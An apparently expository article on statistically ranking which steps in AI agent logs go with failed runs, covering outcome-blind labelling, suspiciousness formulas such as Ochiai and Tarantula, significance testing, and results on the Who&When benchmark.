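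"Tool returned partial data" is a useful label as long as someone can apply it at that point in the run without knowing the correct answer or the final outcome. "Returned wrong results" usually requires knowing one of these. A failed check can be labeled without either, but it often reflects an earlier mistake, so it is safer to keep it with the responses.

### Hiding the outcome from the labeller

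Seeing a run's outcome can also change how a person or model labels its steps. The labeler may check a failed run more closely for mistakes, and may label a vague query "poor search" there but just "search" in a successful run.

A labeller who knows which runs failed can make a step look linked to failure when it isn't. Suppose 10 of 20 failed runs and 10 of 20 successful runs contain a vague query. If the labeller marks nine of the vague queries in the failed runs as "poor search" but five in the successful runs, the label will be almost twice as common in failures. A labeller who doesn't know the outcomes may miss just as many, but has less reason to miss more in one group than the other. Errors that are equally likely in both groups mostly weaken real associations, as random errors in the pass or fail verdicts do.

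Even with the verdict deleted from the log, a labeller can often tell that a run failed because it ends with a failed test, a timeout or an apology. It is safer to show the labeller one step at a time, with the earlier steps for context but none of the later ones, and to mix steps from failed and successful runs in random order. Ge and colleagues process logs in chunks, which limits how much the model reads at once, but they describe no measure for hiding the outcome.

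Fixed rules can have the same problem. For MetaGPT, another system in Duminică's study, the rules label a reviewer's criticism as "failed check" when it appears "on fail-path traces". If that phrase refers to the outcome of the run, the same criticism would get a different label in a successful run.

Labelling errors can also be more common in failed runs. A language model rated Duminică's labels as acceptable for 26 of 30 HyperAgent logs, and the other four were all among the 14 failed runs. Failed logs may be harder to label, but the ratings could also be biased, because the model was given each run's outcome, though it was instructed to ignore it.

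A developer can test for this bias by labelling a sample of steps twice, once with the runs' outcomes visible and once with them hidden. If a label is more common in failed runs than in successful ones only when the outcomes are visible, the labeller's bias probably explains the difference.

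## Scoring steps by how closely they go with failure

Once the steps have labels, scoring them is mostly arithmetic. The formulas use these symbols for the four counts of a step type:

| | Runs with the step | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | $f_1$ | $f_0$ |
| Successful runs | $s_1$ | $s_0$ |

Each run counts once, no matter how often the step occurs in it. The totals $F = f_1 + f_0$ and $S = s_1 + s_0$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs, so they are the same for every step type.

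Take an invented example, a web-research agent that fails 10 of its 20 runs of one task. Four of its step types have these counts:

| Step type | $f_1$ | $f_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search query | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Making a plan | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| File error | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Reading a page by screenshot | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

The poor query is the clearest candidate for a step linked to failure. Planning and the file error were each as common in successful runs as in failed ones. Screenshot reading is harder to judge because it occurred in only two runs, both of which failed.

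### Five formulas

Tarantula compares how common a step is in the two groups of runs:

$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{f_1/F}{f_1/F + s_1/S}.$$

A score of 0.5 means the step is equally common in failed and successful runs, and a score of 1 means it never occurred in a successful run.

Kulczynski2 and Ochiai combine two other shares: the share of failed runs that contain the step, $f_1/F$, and the share of runs with the step that failed, $f_1/(f_1+s_1)$. Kulczynski2 is their ordinary average, and Ochiai is their geometric mean (the square root of their product):

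$$\text{Kulczynski2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{f_1}{F} + \frac{f_1}{f_1+s_1}\right), \qquad \text{Ochiai} = \frac{f_1}{\sqrt{F\,(f_1+s_1)}}.$$

Jaccard starts from all runs that failed, contained the step, or both, and gives the fraction that did both. DStar divides the square of $f_1$ by the number of runs that speak against the step, which are the successful runs with it and the failed runs without it:

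$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{f_1}{F + s_1}, \qquad \text{DStar} = \frac{f_1^2}{s_1 + f_0}.$$

DStar's exponent is adjustable but is usually 2. DStar has no upper limit, while the other four scores run from 0 to 1. Each score is used only to rank the steps, so a DStar score of 16 cannot be compared with an Ochiai score of 0.80.

For the poor query, 8 of the 10 failed runs contain it, and 8 of the 10 runs that contain it failed. Both shares are 0.8, so Ochiai and Kulczynski2 are 0.80 too. The full results are:

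| Step type | Tarantula | Ochiai | Jaccard | DStar | Kulczynski2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search query | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 16.0 | 0.80 |
| Making a plan | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.75 |
| File error | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Reading a page by screenshot | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Four of the formulas rank the poor query first and planning second, although planning doesn't help explain why runs fail. Tarantula ranks screenshot reading first.

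### Why Tarantula picks a different step

If a step never occurs in a successful run, $s_1$ is 0 and Tarantula equals 1, the top score, whether the step occurred in only one failed run or all ten. Schouwenaars gives this as the reason Tarantula has fallen out of use. Very detailed labels make the problem worse because they produce many steps that occur only once, in a single failed run.

Tarantula works better on ordinary programs than on agents. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), which adapts fault localization to models that control robots, illustrates the formula with a small program that multiplies by 0.20 where it should multiply by 0.10. The faulty block of code scores 1.00 and ranks first. An agent's mistakes cause failure less reliably. A poor query can still turn up the right page by luck, or the agent may search again and recover, so even a harmful step will often occur in some successful runs.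 Tarantula then ranks it below any rare step that happened to occur only in failures.

Ochiai gives screenshot reading a lower score because the step is missing from eight of the ten failures, but misread screenshots may still have caused the other two. A developer can't tell from the four counts whether those two are the same two failures that lack the poor query. If they are, every failure contains one of the two steps, and both are worth investigating. But if both also contain the poor query, screenshot reading covers no additional failures, so there is much less reason to investigate it. A developer can check this by setting aside the runs that contain the top-ranked step and looking at what the remaining failures have in common.

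### Why a step found in every run scores well

Planning ranks second under Ochiai because it occurs in every failed run, even though it also occurs in every successful one. Its score is 0.71, the geometric mean of the share of failed runs that include planning (1) and the share of runs with planning that failed (0.5).

The same thing happens with any common step. Suppose that a step occurs in a share $r$ of failed runs and the same share $r$ of successful runs, so that it is unrelated to the outcome. Substituting $f_1 = rF$ and $s_1 = rS$ gives

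$$\text{Ochiai} = \sqrt{r \cdot \frac{F}{F+S}}.$$

An uninformative step gets a higher Ochiai score the more common it is and the more often the agent fails. A step found in all 20 runs, for example, scores 0.71 if 10 of them fail and 0.95 if 18 do. Ochiai therefore has no fixed score that means "no association", whereas Tarantula's is always 0.5.

Two published rankings show the effect. In Duminică's 130 runs of ChatDev, a multi-agent system for writing software, the top pattern of actions had an Ochiai score of 0.70 but was common in both failed and successful runs. Because 93 of the runs failed, a pattern found in about 68% of both failed and successful runs would also score 0.70. The top pattern in Duminică's 186 runs of a single coding task scored only slightly higher, at 0.79, but the share of failed runs containing it was 63 percentage points higher than the share of successful runs.

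In Nguyen's worked example, 11 of 20 runs failed, so a role with full weight in every run would score $\sqrt{11/20} = 0.742$. The code-searching helper ranked first with a score of 0.741, so differences between failed and successful runs contributed almost nothing to its rank.

Duminică's upper limit of 75% of runs would remove planning from the example but keep the file error, which is just as uninformative and merely less common. A better check is the difference between the two rates,

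$$\text{difference} = \frac{f_1}{F} - \frac{s_1}{S}.$$

The difference is 0.6 for the poor query, 0.2 for screenshot reading, and exactly 0 for planning and the file error. Duminică requires a difference of at least 0.10 before testing a pattern for statistical significance, but still orders the list by Ochiai, so the ChatDev pattern stayed in first place, marked as "descriptive" instead of significant. Sorting by the difference, or at least dropping steps whose difference is close to zero, would avoid this.

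The bias towards common steps is strongest in Op2, a formula that both Duminică and Schouwenaars include in their comparisons:

$$\text{Op2} = f_1 - \frac{s_1}{S+1}.$$

The fraction is always less than 1, so one extra failed run outweighs any number of successful ones. In the example, planning scores 9.09 and the poor query 7.82. This ranking makes sense for a program with a single bug, where every failing test must have executed the faulty line, so any line that a failing test skipped can be ruled out. It makes much less sense for an agent that fails in several ways.

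### Choosing a formula

Researchers have spent more than two decades looking for better formulas. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026) recounts that Tarantula's developers used their formula to colour lines of source code by suspiciousness. Others borrowed Ochiai from molecular biology and found it more accurate on several benchmarks, and some have used genetic programming, an automated search that imitates evolution, to generate new formulas. Mathematical proofs show that certain formulas are optimal, but only under stated assumptions about the program and its faults.

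For agents, the choice among the better formulas seems to matter less than the labels and the runs. Passos and colleagues compared 42 formulas on their hand-programmed agents, and ten tied for the best accuracy. Nguyen found no formula consistently better than the others on five coding tasks, and Schouwenaars, with three tasks, got the best average results from Kulczynski2. These comparisons are too small to settle which formula is best, but they give little reason to expect much from switching between, say, Ochiai and Kulczynski2.

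Duminică also combines five formulas (Tarantula, Ochiai, DStar, Jaccard and Op2) by adding up a step's ranks. If formula $m$ puts a step in place $r_m$, the combined score is

$$\sum_m \frac{1}{60 + r_m}.$$

The combined score produced the same top three patterns as Ochiai alone in all four multi-agent systems. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the formulas use the same four counts and most of them share the bias towards common steps. In the 20-run example, the combined score is 0.0814 for the poor query and 0.0807 for planning, so planning scores almost as high even though it is uninformative.

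No formula can separate steps that have the same four counts. If the agent opens an irrelevant page every time it makes the poor query, and never otherwise, the query and the page visit will tie under every formula. *VoxelSBFL* gives tied items the same rank, while Ge and colleagues count an attribution as wrong unless the responsible step is alone in first place. Nguyen orders tied items alphabetically, which makes the top result depend on the steps' names. A developer is better off reading tied steps together and starting with the one that usually comes earliest, since it may have led to the others.

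### Scoring a missing step

A step type can also record something the agent left out. Suppose the agent in the example checks its answer against a second source in 3 of the 10 failed runs and 9 of the 10 successful ones. If checking is scored as an ordinary step, its Ochiai score is 0.27, near the bottom of the list, so a developer who reads from the top may never reach it.

The counts for "did not check the answer" are those of checking with the columns swapped, so seven failed runs and one successful run have this step type:

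$$\text{Ochiai}(\text{no check}) = \frac{f_0}{\sqrt{F\,(f_0+s_0)}} = \frac{7}{\sqrt{10 \times 8}} = 0.78.$$

That puts the missing check just behind the poor query. Tarantula gives it 0.88, above the query's 0.80.

Adding an absence for every step type can skew the ranking. Most steps are rare, so their absences are common, and Ochiai tends to give common features higher scores. "Did not read by screenshot" is true of eight failed runs and all ten successful ones, yet it scores 0.60, while reading by screenshot scores 0.45. Going by this ranking, the agent should take more screenshots, even though screenshots occurred only in failed runs.

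The difference in rates avoids this contradiction, because the differences for a step and for its absence are always equal in size and opposite in sign. Checking the answer has a difference of $0.3 - 0.9 = -0.6$, the same size as the poor query's but negative. A developer can therefore compute one number per step type and look for large positive values, where the step may do harm, and large negative values, where omitting it may do harm.

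A missing step should also count only in runs that got far enough for the step to matter. A run that crashes on its third step lacks everything that normally happens later, so counting those absences adds noise and makes skipping any late step look harmful, when the crash explains them all. A label such as "submitted an answer without checking it" avoids this because it applies only to runs that got as far as submitting. Unlike "never checked", it also gives the developer a place in the log to read.

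### When no run succeeds

If all runs fail, $S$ and $s_1$ are both 0. The Tarantula formula then contains 0/0 and is undefined, which is why *VoxelSBFL* states it only for cases with at least one failing and one passing test. Software that treats 0/0 as 0 will give every step that occurred a score of 1, so those steps all tie. Tarantula did worst of the formulas Ge and colleagues tried, which they attribute mainly to its reliance on successful runs.

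The other formulas still produce a ranking, but its meaning changes. Every run that contains a step has failed, so the share of runs with the step that failed is always 1, and Kulczynski2 becomes

$$\text{Kulczynski2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{f_1}{F}\right).$$

Ochiai becomes $\sqrt{f_1/F}$, Jaccard becomes $f_1/F$, and DStar becomes $f_1^2/f_0$, which is infinite for a step found in every run. All of these increase with $f_1$ and depend on nothing else that varies between steps, so they rank the most common step first.

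If the example had only its ten failed runs, Kulczynski2 would be 1.00 for planning, 0.90 for the poor query, 0.65 for the file error and 0.60 for screenshot reading. Planning would move to the top, and the file error would overtake screenshot reading. A fault that occurred in all ten runs would only tie with planning. The scores would look as precise as before, so software that reports them should also report how many runs succeeded.

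A single success doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 19 runs fail and one succeeds, and that a harmful step occurs in 15 of the failures but not in the success. The harmful step's Kulczynski2 score is 0.89, while planning, which occurs in all 20 runs, scores 0.98. The difference in rates ranks the harmful step higher (0.79 against 0 for planning), but it relies on just one successful run, which may have lacked the step by chance.

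### A score designed for agents

Ge and colleagues use a more elaborate score, which builds on Kulczynski2 and adds information about repetition and about which agent acted. Their aim is to explain one particular failed run, so they score the steps of that run and use the repeated runs for comparison. The score is a product of four factors:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot K_\lambda \cdot (1+\beta) \cdot (1+\gamma).$$

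Here $K_\lambda$ is a version of Kulczynski2, $\alpha$ depends on how often the step occurs in the failed run under investigation, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe how typical the step is of the agent that took it.

These equations come from the September 2025 preprint. The abstract of the published version, *Spectrum-Based Failure Attribution for Multi-agent Systems* by Ge, Xie and colleagues, describes the same two groups of factors, one for agents and one for actions, but doesn't show whether any equations changed. The calculations below therefore apply to the preprint's formula, and anyone implementing the score should start from the published equations.

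#### Decayed counts

In $K_\lambda$, a run that contains a step $m$ times adds $\lambda^{m-1}$ to the count instead of 1. With the default $\lambda = 0.9$, a run adds 1 if the step occurs once, 0.9 if it occurs twice and 0.81 if it occurs three times. Let $f_\lambda$ be the sum over failed runs and $s_\lambda$ the sum over successful runs. Then

$$K_\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{f_\lambda}{f_\lambda + f_0} + \frac{f_\lambda}{f_\lambda + s_\lambda}\right).$$

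The decay is meant to reduce the influence of steps that recur everywhere, such as planning. But it also makes a step look less suspicious when failed runs repeat it more often than successful runs do, and more suspicious when successful runs repeat it more. Suppose a step occurs in all 20 runs, once in each failed run and five times in each successful run. The successful runs then add only 6.56 to the count instead of 10, and $K_\lambda$ rises from 0.75 to 0.80. If the failed runs instead take the step five times and the successful runs take it once, $K_\lambda$ falls to 0.70.

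#### The repetition factor

The factor $\alpha$ pushes in the other direction. If the step occurs $m$ times in the failed run under investigation,

$$\alpha = 1 + \log_{1/\lambda} m.$$

The reasoning is that an agent stuck on a problem tends to repeat the action that got it stuck, as when Magentic-One repeated its poor search in the fish-bag run.

The size of this factor is surprising. For a step that occurs once, the logarithm is 0 and $\alpha = 1$. For a step that occurs twice, with $\lambda = 0.9$,

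$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/0.9)} \approx 7.6.$$

Three occurrences give 11.4, and ten give 22.9. By comparison, $K_\lambda$ can't exceed 1, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together multiply a score by at most 4, so one repetition can outweigh a large difference in how closely two steps go with failure.

The size of the boost also depends heavily on $\lambda$. For two occurrences, $\alpha$ is 2.6 at $\lambda = 0.65$ and 14.5 at $\lambda = 0.95$. At $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha$ is undefined because the logarithm has base 1. Ge and colleagues still report results for that setting, so their software presumably handles it separately.

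#### The agent factors

For a step type taken by a given agent, $\gamma$ is the number of runs that contain the step divided by the number of runs in which the agent acts. $\beta$ is the number of times the step occurs across all runs divided by the agent's total number of actions. Ge and colleagues introduced these ratios so that an agent wouldn't dominate the ranking just by acting more often than the others.

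Neither factor uses the outcome of a run, so both raise the score of whatever an agent typically does, whether it helps or harms. In the fish-bag task, this could rank a misleading file error above the poor search that occurred in all three failed runs and in neither successful run. The agent that reads local files acted in only one of the five runs. If its failed attempt to open a file was its only action, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, and the error gets the maximum boost of 4. Its $K_\lambda$ is 0.67, so its total is 2.67. The search has a perfect $K_\lambda$ of 1, but if it had occurred only once in each failed run, its total would be at most 2.56. In the actual run it occurred twice, and $\alpha$ lifts its total above 12.

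A single agent acts in every run, so $\gamma$ simplifies to the share of all runs that contain the step, and $\beta$ to the share of all recorded steps that are of this type. $\beta$ will usually be small because a run contains many types of step. $\gamma$ can be as high as 1 and is highest for routine steps.

#### The whole score in the 20-run example

Suppose each of the 20 runs has 20 steps, 400 in total, and the failed run under investigation contains a plan, a poor query and a file error. The table gives each step's score if it occurs once in every run that contains it, and if it occurs twice in the run under investigation and once in each other run that contains it.

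| Step type | Difference in rates | Score if it occurs once | Score if it occurs twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a plan | 0 | 1.58 | 11.95 |
| Poor search query | 0.6 | 1.23 | 9.32 |
| File error | 0 | 0.53 | 3.93 |

If no step repeats, planning scores higher than the poor query. Kulczynski2 alone gives the query 0.80 and planning 0.75, but $\gamma$ doubles planning's score because planning occurs in every run, and multiplies the query's by only 1.5. If the agent makes the poor query twice and repeats nothing else, the query ranks first by a wide margin. But if the agent makes the query once and tries twice to open the missing file, the file error ranks first with a score of 3.93, although it is no more common in failed runs than in successful ones.

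When no runs succeed, the score depends even more on repetition, because $K_\lambda$ lies between 0.5 and 1 for every step and can change the score by at most a factor of two. The ranking then mostly reflects the steps that the failed run repeated and those the agent takes routinely.

Broad labels make this worse. A coding agent may open a dozen files in a normal run, and if every one is labelled "opened a file", $\alpha$ for that step is about 24.6. More specific labels would split the same actions into a dozen step types, each with an $\alpha$ of 1. A labelling decision unrelated to the fault can therefore change the score more than twentyfold.

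Despite these problems, the full score did better than plain Kulczynski2 in Ge and colleagues' tests. Those tests used multi-agent systems, where repeated actions may well be a useful sign of trouble. For a single agent, a developer can account for repetition without the large multiplier by making it a step type, such as "made another poor query after the first one failed". The developer can then use the four counts to check whether successful runs repeat themselves in the same way, which isn't possible with $\alpha$ because it comes from one failed run.

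## Telling a real association from coincidence

A suspiciousness score ranks steps, but some step will rank first even if none of them affects the outcome. In the invented web-research example, the poor query occurred in 8 of the 10 failed runs and 2 of the 10 successful ones. Before acting on that difference, a developer needs to know how often a step unrelated to failure would show one at least as large by chance.

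### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test works this out by keeping the totals fixed. Ten of the 20 runs failed, and ten contain the query. If the query has nothing to do with failure, every set of ten runs is equally likely to be the set that contains it. There are 184,756 such sets. Of these, 2,025 include eight failures, 100 include nine, and one includes all ten. The chance of finding at least the observed eight failures among the runs with the query is therefore 2,126/184,756, or 0.0115.

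For any step type, let $n = f_1 + s_1$ be the number of runs that contain it. The general formula is

$$p = \sum_{k=f_1}^{\min(F,\,n)} \frac{\binom{F}{k}\binom{S}{n-k}}{\binom{F+S}{n}}.$$

This *p-value* means that if a step found in ten runs had no link to failure, such a split would still occur in about one of every 87 sets of runs. It is not the probability that the query is harmless. It is one-sided, because it covers only splits towards failure. A developer equally interested in steps whose absence goes with failure should double it.

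The formula printed in Duminică's thesis gives only the probability of the observed split, without adding those of the more extreme splits. This makes little difference for the poor query (0.0110 instead of 0.0115), but a step found in six failures and four successes would get 0.24 instead of 0.33.

### Testing many steps at once

The developer noticed the query because it came top of a list, so its p-value of 0.0115 is less convincing than it would be if the developer had suspected the query from the start. Suppose the logs contain 200 step types, each found in ten of the 20 runs and none related to failure. On average, 2.3 of them would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly toward failure by chance. If the step types vary independently, the chance of at least one such split is 90%.

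The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, however the step types are related. With 200 step types, the threshold is 0.00025, and the p-value for the poor query is far above it. A step found in nine failures and one success is also above the threshold, with a p-value of 0.00055. A step found in all ten failures and no successes has a p-value of 0.000005, which is well below it.

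A test this strict also makes the associations that pass it look stronger than they are. A step that truly occurs in 80% of failures and 20% of successes will pass only if, by chance, it appears in nearly all of the sampled failures and almost none of the sampled successes. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against assuming that such a large effect in a small sample must be real. In their simulations of unrelated quantities, the correlations that passed as significant ranged from about 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations, but only from 0.2 to 0.25 with 100.

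#### Steps that can never pass

Some sets of runs are too small for any step's link to failure to be statistically significant. In the five fish-bag runs, the poor search occurred in all three failures and neither success. This is encouraging, but there are ten ways to choose three runs from five, so even a perfect split has a p-value of 0.10.

The same limit applies to rare steps in larger sets. With ten failures and ten successes, a step that occurs in only two runs, both failures, has a p-value of 0.24. A step must occur in at least four runs to get below 0.05, and if all four failed, its p-value is 0.043. To get below 0.00025, it must occur in nine, ten or eleven runs. Very common steps have the same problem as rare ones. For example, planning occurs in all 20 runs, so its p-value is always 1.

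*A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) explains that the correction needn't count step types that can't reach the threshold, because they can't produce a false finding. Suppose only 40 of the 200 step types occur in 8 to 12 runs. Only those 40 could reach 0.05/40 = 0.00125, so that can be the threshold, and the step found in nine failures and one success now passes.

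#### Accepting a few false findings

A developer looking for places to start reading may tolerate some false leads. The Benjamini-Hochberg method therefore controls the *false-discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among everything that passes. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last place $k$ in the list where

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05.$$

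Every step type up to that place passes. With 200 step types, the limit is 0.00025 for first place, 0.0005 for second and 0.00075 for third. A step type with a p-value of 0.00055 would not pass on its own, but three with that p-value would all pass. To pass, the poor query would need at least 46 other step types with p-values as low as its own.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or rise and fall together in certain ways. Steps that replace each other, such as a good query and a poor one, may break that condition. Hämäläinen and Webb describe a variant that allows any relationship between the tests, but its limits are almost six times stricter for 200 step types.

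### A worked procedure and its filters

Duminică combines several of these checks, with thresholds fixed before the analysis:

1. Apply the frequency limits: at least three failed runs, at least five runs overall and at most 75% of runs.
2. Require a difference in rates of at least 10 percentage points.
3. Keep the 20 patterns with the highest Ochiai scores.
4. Apply a one-sided Fisher's exact test to each, then the Benjamini-Hochberg method at 5%.
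5. Draw 100 new sets of runs from the original set and check how often each pattern stays in the top ten.

The minimum counts remove patterns that have little chance of passing the test, but they don't make the remaining patterns reliable. Even in the thesis's 186 runs of one task, 71 of which failed, a pattern that appeared in five runs, all of them failures, would have a p-value of 0.0074. That isn't low enough on its own when 20 patterns are tested. Patterns outside the top 20 aren't tested, so they may still be linked to failure.

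Steps 2 and 3 have a subtler problem, because they use the same outcomes to choose the patterns and to test them. The correction counts only 20 tests, although those 20 are the most extreme of a longer list. Consider again the 200 unrelated step types, each found in ten of 20 runs and varying independently. If the developer tests only the top 20, the chance of at least one false finding is about 17%, not 5%. Testing all 200 with the same method lowers that chance to about 0.1%.

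In *Filtering, FDR and power*, van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010) found the same effect in 1,000 simulated sets of genetic data. Filtering genes by the difference between the two groups raised the false-discovery rate above its 5% target, and removing more genes raised it further. Filters that didn't use the groups had little effect on the rate. Using data twice is therefore not always a mistake, as *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues. That paper quotes the condition that the selection must be independent of the test result when there is no real effect. The limits on how many runs contain a pattern meet this condition because they don't depend on outcomes, but strictly speaking, the minimum of three failed runs doesn't meet it because it does depend on them.

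The filters hardly matter for the top pattern in the 186 runs. A gap of 63 percentage points over that many runs would pass even a correction that counted each of the 4,096 possible sequences of four labels as a separate test. The filters are a greater concern with 20 or 30 runs.

### Shuffling the outcomes

A developer can also use the actual logs to measure what associations would appear by chance. The developer shuffles the pass and fail verdicts among the runs, leaving each run's steps unchanged, and repeats the whole analysis, including the filters. Any association that remains is accidental. The developer records the smallest p-value among all the step types after each shuffle, then compares the smallest p-value in the real data with those recorded values.

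Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues (2015) use permutation testing in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* because it accounts for overlap between patterns. If ten step types are near-duplicates, their associations with failure rise and fall together in every shuffle, so they count as roughly one test rather than the ten that Bonferroni would count. Llinares López and colleagues needed 1,000 to 10,000 shuffles for reliable results.

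The value recorded for each shuffle should be a p-value, not an Ochiai score. The planning step has an Ochiai score of 0.71 however the verdicts are shuffled, so the highest score in every shuffle would be at least 0.71.

If $b$ of $m$ shuffles do at least as well as the real data, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

If $b$ of $m$ shuffles match or beat the real result, the p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. With 999 shuffles and 30 that match or beat the real result, it is 0.031. The simpler fraction $b/m$ can equal zero. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) show that this is dangerous when there are many tests. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

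Shuffling can't make up for a shortage of runs. The five fish-bag runs have only ten possible arrangements of verdicts, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. The method also assumes the runs are independent and interchangeable. If half of them happened during a server problem that caused both retries and failures, shuffling across all the runs would make the retries look significant. Shuffling only within each batch would avoid this.

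### Checking whether the ranking is stable

Duminică's procedure ends with a *bootstrap*. It draws runs at random from the original set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some runs appear several times and others not at all. If the top-ranked step changes from one new set to the next, its rank depends on a few particular runs.

In the 186 runs of one task, the top pattern kept first place in 84% of the new sets. The next two patterns scored almost as high, so it is unsurprising that the top pattern sometimes lost first place.

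A stable rank isn't evidence of an association, though. The ChatDev pattern that Ochiai ranked first, largely because it was common, kept its place in nearly every new set. The bootstrap also doesn't show when there are too few runs. The poor search in the fish-bag example has a perfect score in every new set that contains both outcomes, so it would look completely stable even though it is based on only five runs.

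In *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, Hall and Miller (2009) prove that the usual bootstrap can also misjudge how much ranks vary when two items are tied or nearly tied. It draws new sets from the observed data, so it treats any accidental gap between the two items as real. Drawing smaller sets reduces the problem, but someone has to choose their size. It is probably enough for a developer to group steps that often swap ranks and read them all.

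### Using the same run twice

Ge and colleagues rank the steps of one failed run by comparing it with 20 repeats, but they also include the original run in the count. Because every candidate step comes from that run, each one starts with one failure counted against it.

Leaving out the original run can change the results considerably when there are few runs. In the fish-bag task, the misleading file error occurred only in the original run, so leaving that run out removes all the evidence linking the error to failure. The poor search still perfectly separates failed runs from successful ones, but its p-value rises from 0.10 to 0.17. In the 20-run example, if one of the ten failures prompted the analysis and contained the poor query, leaving it out raises the query's p-value from 0.0115 to 0.0185. There was another reason to leave out the original runs in Ge and colleagues' tests. Those logs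 came from an existing benchmark, while the repeats came from the team's own re-implementation of its systems, so the two may not have been comparable.

Even with the original run left out, the ranking and the test still use the same runs. Makin and Orban de Xivry list this as a common mistake called *circular analysis*. A developer can avoid it by forming suspicions on one set of runs and testing them on another. Hämäläinen and Webb describe the usual version, in which the analyst splits the existing data, searches one part freely, and tests a short list of findings on the other.

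Splitting 20 runs in half leaves too few to pick out suspicious steps or to test them. With five failures and five successes, a step found in four failures and one success has a p-value of 0.10. Agent developers can usually collect more runs under the same conditions, an option most scientists lack. Suppose the developer picks the three most suspicious steps from the first 20 runs and tests them on another 20. With only three steps to test, the threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. If the poor query again occurs in eight of ten failures and two of ten successes, it passes, although the same counts fell far short when it was one of 200 candidates.

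The developer should write down the chosen steps, the rules for labelling them and the number of new runs before looking at any new outcomes. Merging two labels because the merged label better separates failed runs from successful ones would again use the same outcomes both to choose the test and to carry it out. Adding runs until the p-value drops below the threshold would do the same.

### Counting runs, not steps

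Twenty runs of 20 steps each contain 400 steps but fewer than 400 independent observations, because all the steps in a run share one outcome, and one poor query tends to lead to another once an agent gets stuck.

Suppose the same retry occurs 12 times in one failed run and once in each of two successful runs. If we count steps, the retry makes up 12 of the 200 steps in failed runs and 2 of the 200 in successful ones, which gives a p-value of 0.006. If we count runs, it occurs in one failed run and two successful ones, so it is slightly more common in successful runs, and the p-value is 0.89. Only the calculation by runs is valid. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe the same error in studies of people, where researchers measure ten participants twice and treat the results as 20 separate observations.

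### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on how common the step is and how often the agent fails. The table compares two steps that are each four times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, so Tarantula would give both a score of 0.80. The common step occurs in 80% of failures and 20% of successes, and the rare step in 20% and 5%. Each entry is the number of fresh runs needed for an 80% chance of a one-sided p-value below 0.05 when the developer tests one step chosen beforehand.

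| Failure rate | Common step | Rare step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 350 |
| 20% | 30 | 200 |
| 50% | 20 | 140 |
| 80% | 30 | 240 |

*Author's own approximate calculation for Fisher's exact test, to the nearest ten runs. It assumes that the share of failures in the set matches the failure rate.*

At a failure rate of 10%, 50 runs contain only about five failures, and a set that happens to contain two or three would need more runs. Passing the Bonferroni threshold for 200 step types takes two to three times as many runs as the table gives. For the common step at a 50% failure rate, that is about 55 runs, compared with 40 if one set of 20 is used to identify a suspect step and a second set of 20 to test it.

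## How often the top-ranked step is the responsible one

A step can be strongly associated with failure without being responsible for it. To measure how often the top-ranked step is the responsible one, researchers need failed runs in which someone has already identified the responsible step. They usually use Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 184 failure logs labelled by three experts. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that 126 of the logs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One, the system in the fish-bag example. CaptainAgent's runs have at most ten steps, while Magentic-One's have between 3 and 65. Each log has one label for the responsible agent and one for the decisive error.

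Who&When contains only failed runs, so a method that compares runs needs new runs of the same tasks. Ge and colleagues rebuilt the systems from the benchmark's descriptions and ran each task 20 more times. They then ranked the step types in the original failed run and counted a hit only if the type containing the labelled step ranked first without a tie.

### Results on Who&When

The method identified the right agent in 106 of the 184 failures (57.6%) and the right step in 54 (29.3%). Random choice would identify the right agent 23.7% of the time and the right step 14.4% of the time. Only the step figure matters to a developer with a single agent, since there are no other agents to choose from.

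Ge and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, look for the error in the original log without rerunning the task. GPT-4o either read the whole log at once, checked it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. They tested each method with and without giving GPT-4o the task's correct answer. The table gives the share of failures in which each method named the right step. The two GPT-4o rows show its best overall result with the answer and without it.

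| Method | CaptainAgent (126 runs) | Magentic-One (58 runs) | All 184 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o without the correct answer | 16.6% | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o with the correct answer | 25.5% | 7.0% | 19.7% |
| Repeated runs, Tarantula | 0.0% | 6.9% | 2.2% |
| Repeated runs, Ochiai | 19.8% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| Repeated runs, full score | 23.8% | 41.4% | 29.3% |

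Repeating CaptainAgent's short runs helped very little. The full score ranked the responsible step first 30 times. Random choice would average about 24 and would reach 30 or more roughly one time in ten. Ochiai was right 25 times, no better than chance. GPT-4o did slightly better than both scores when it was given the correct answer.

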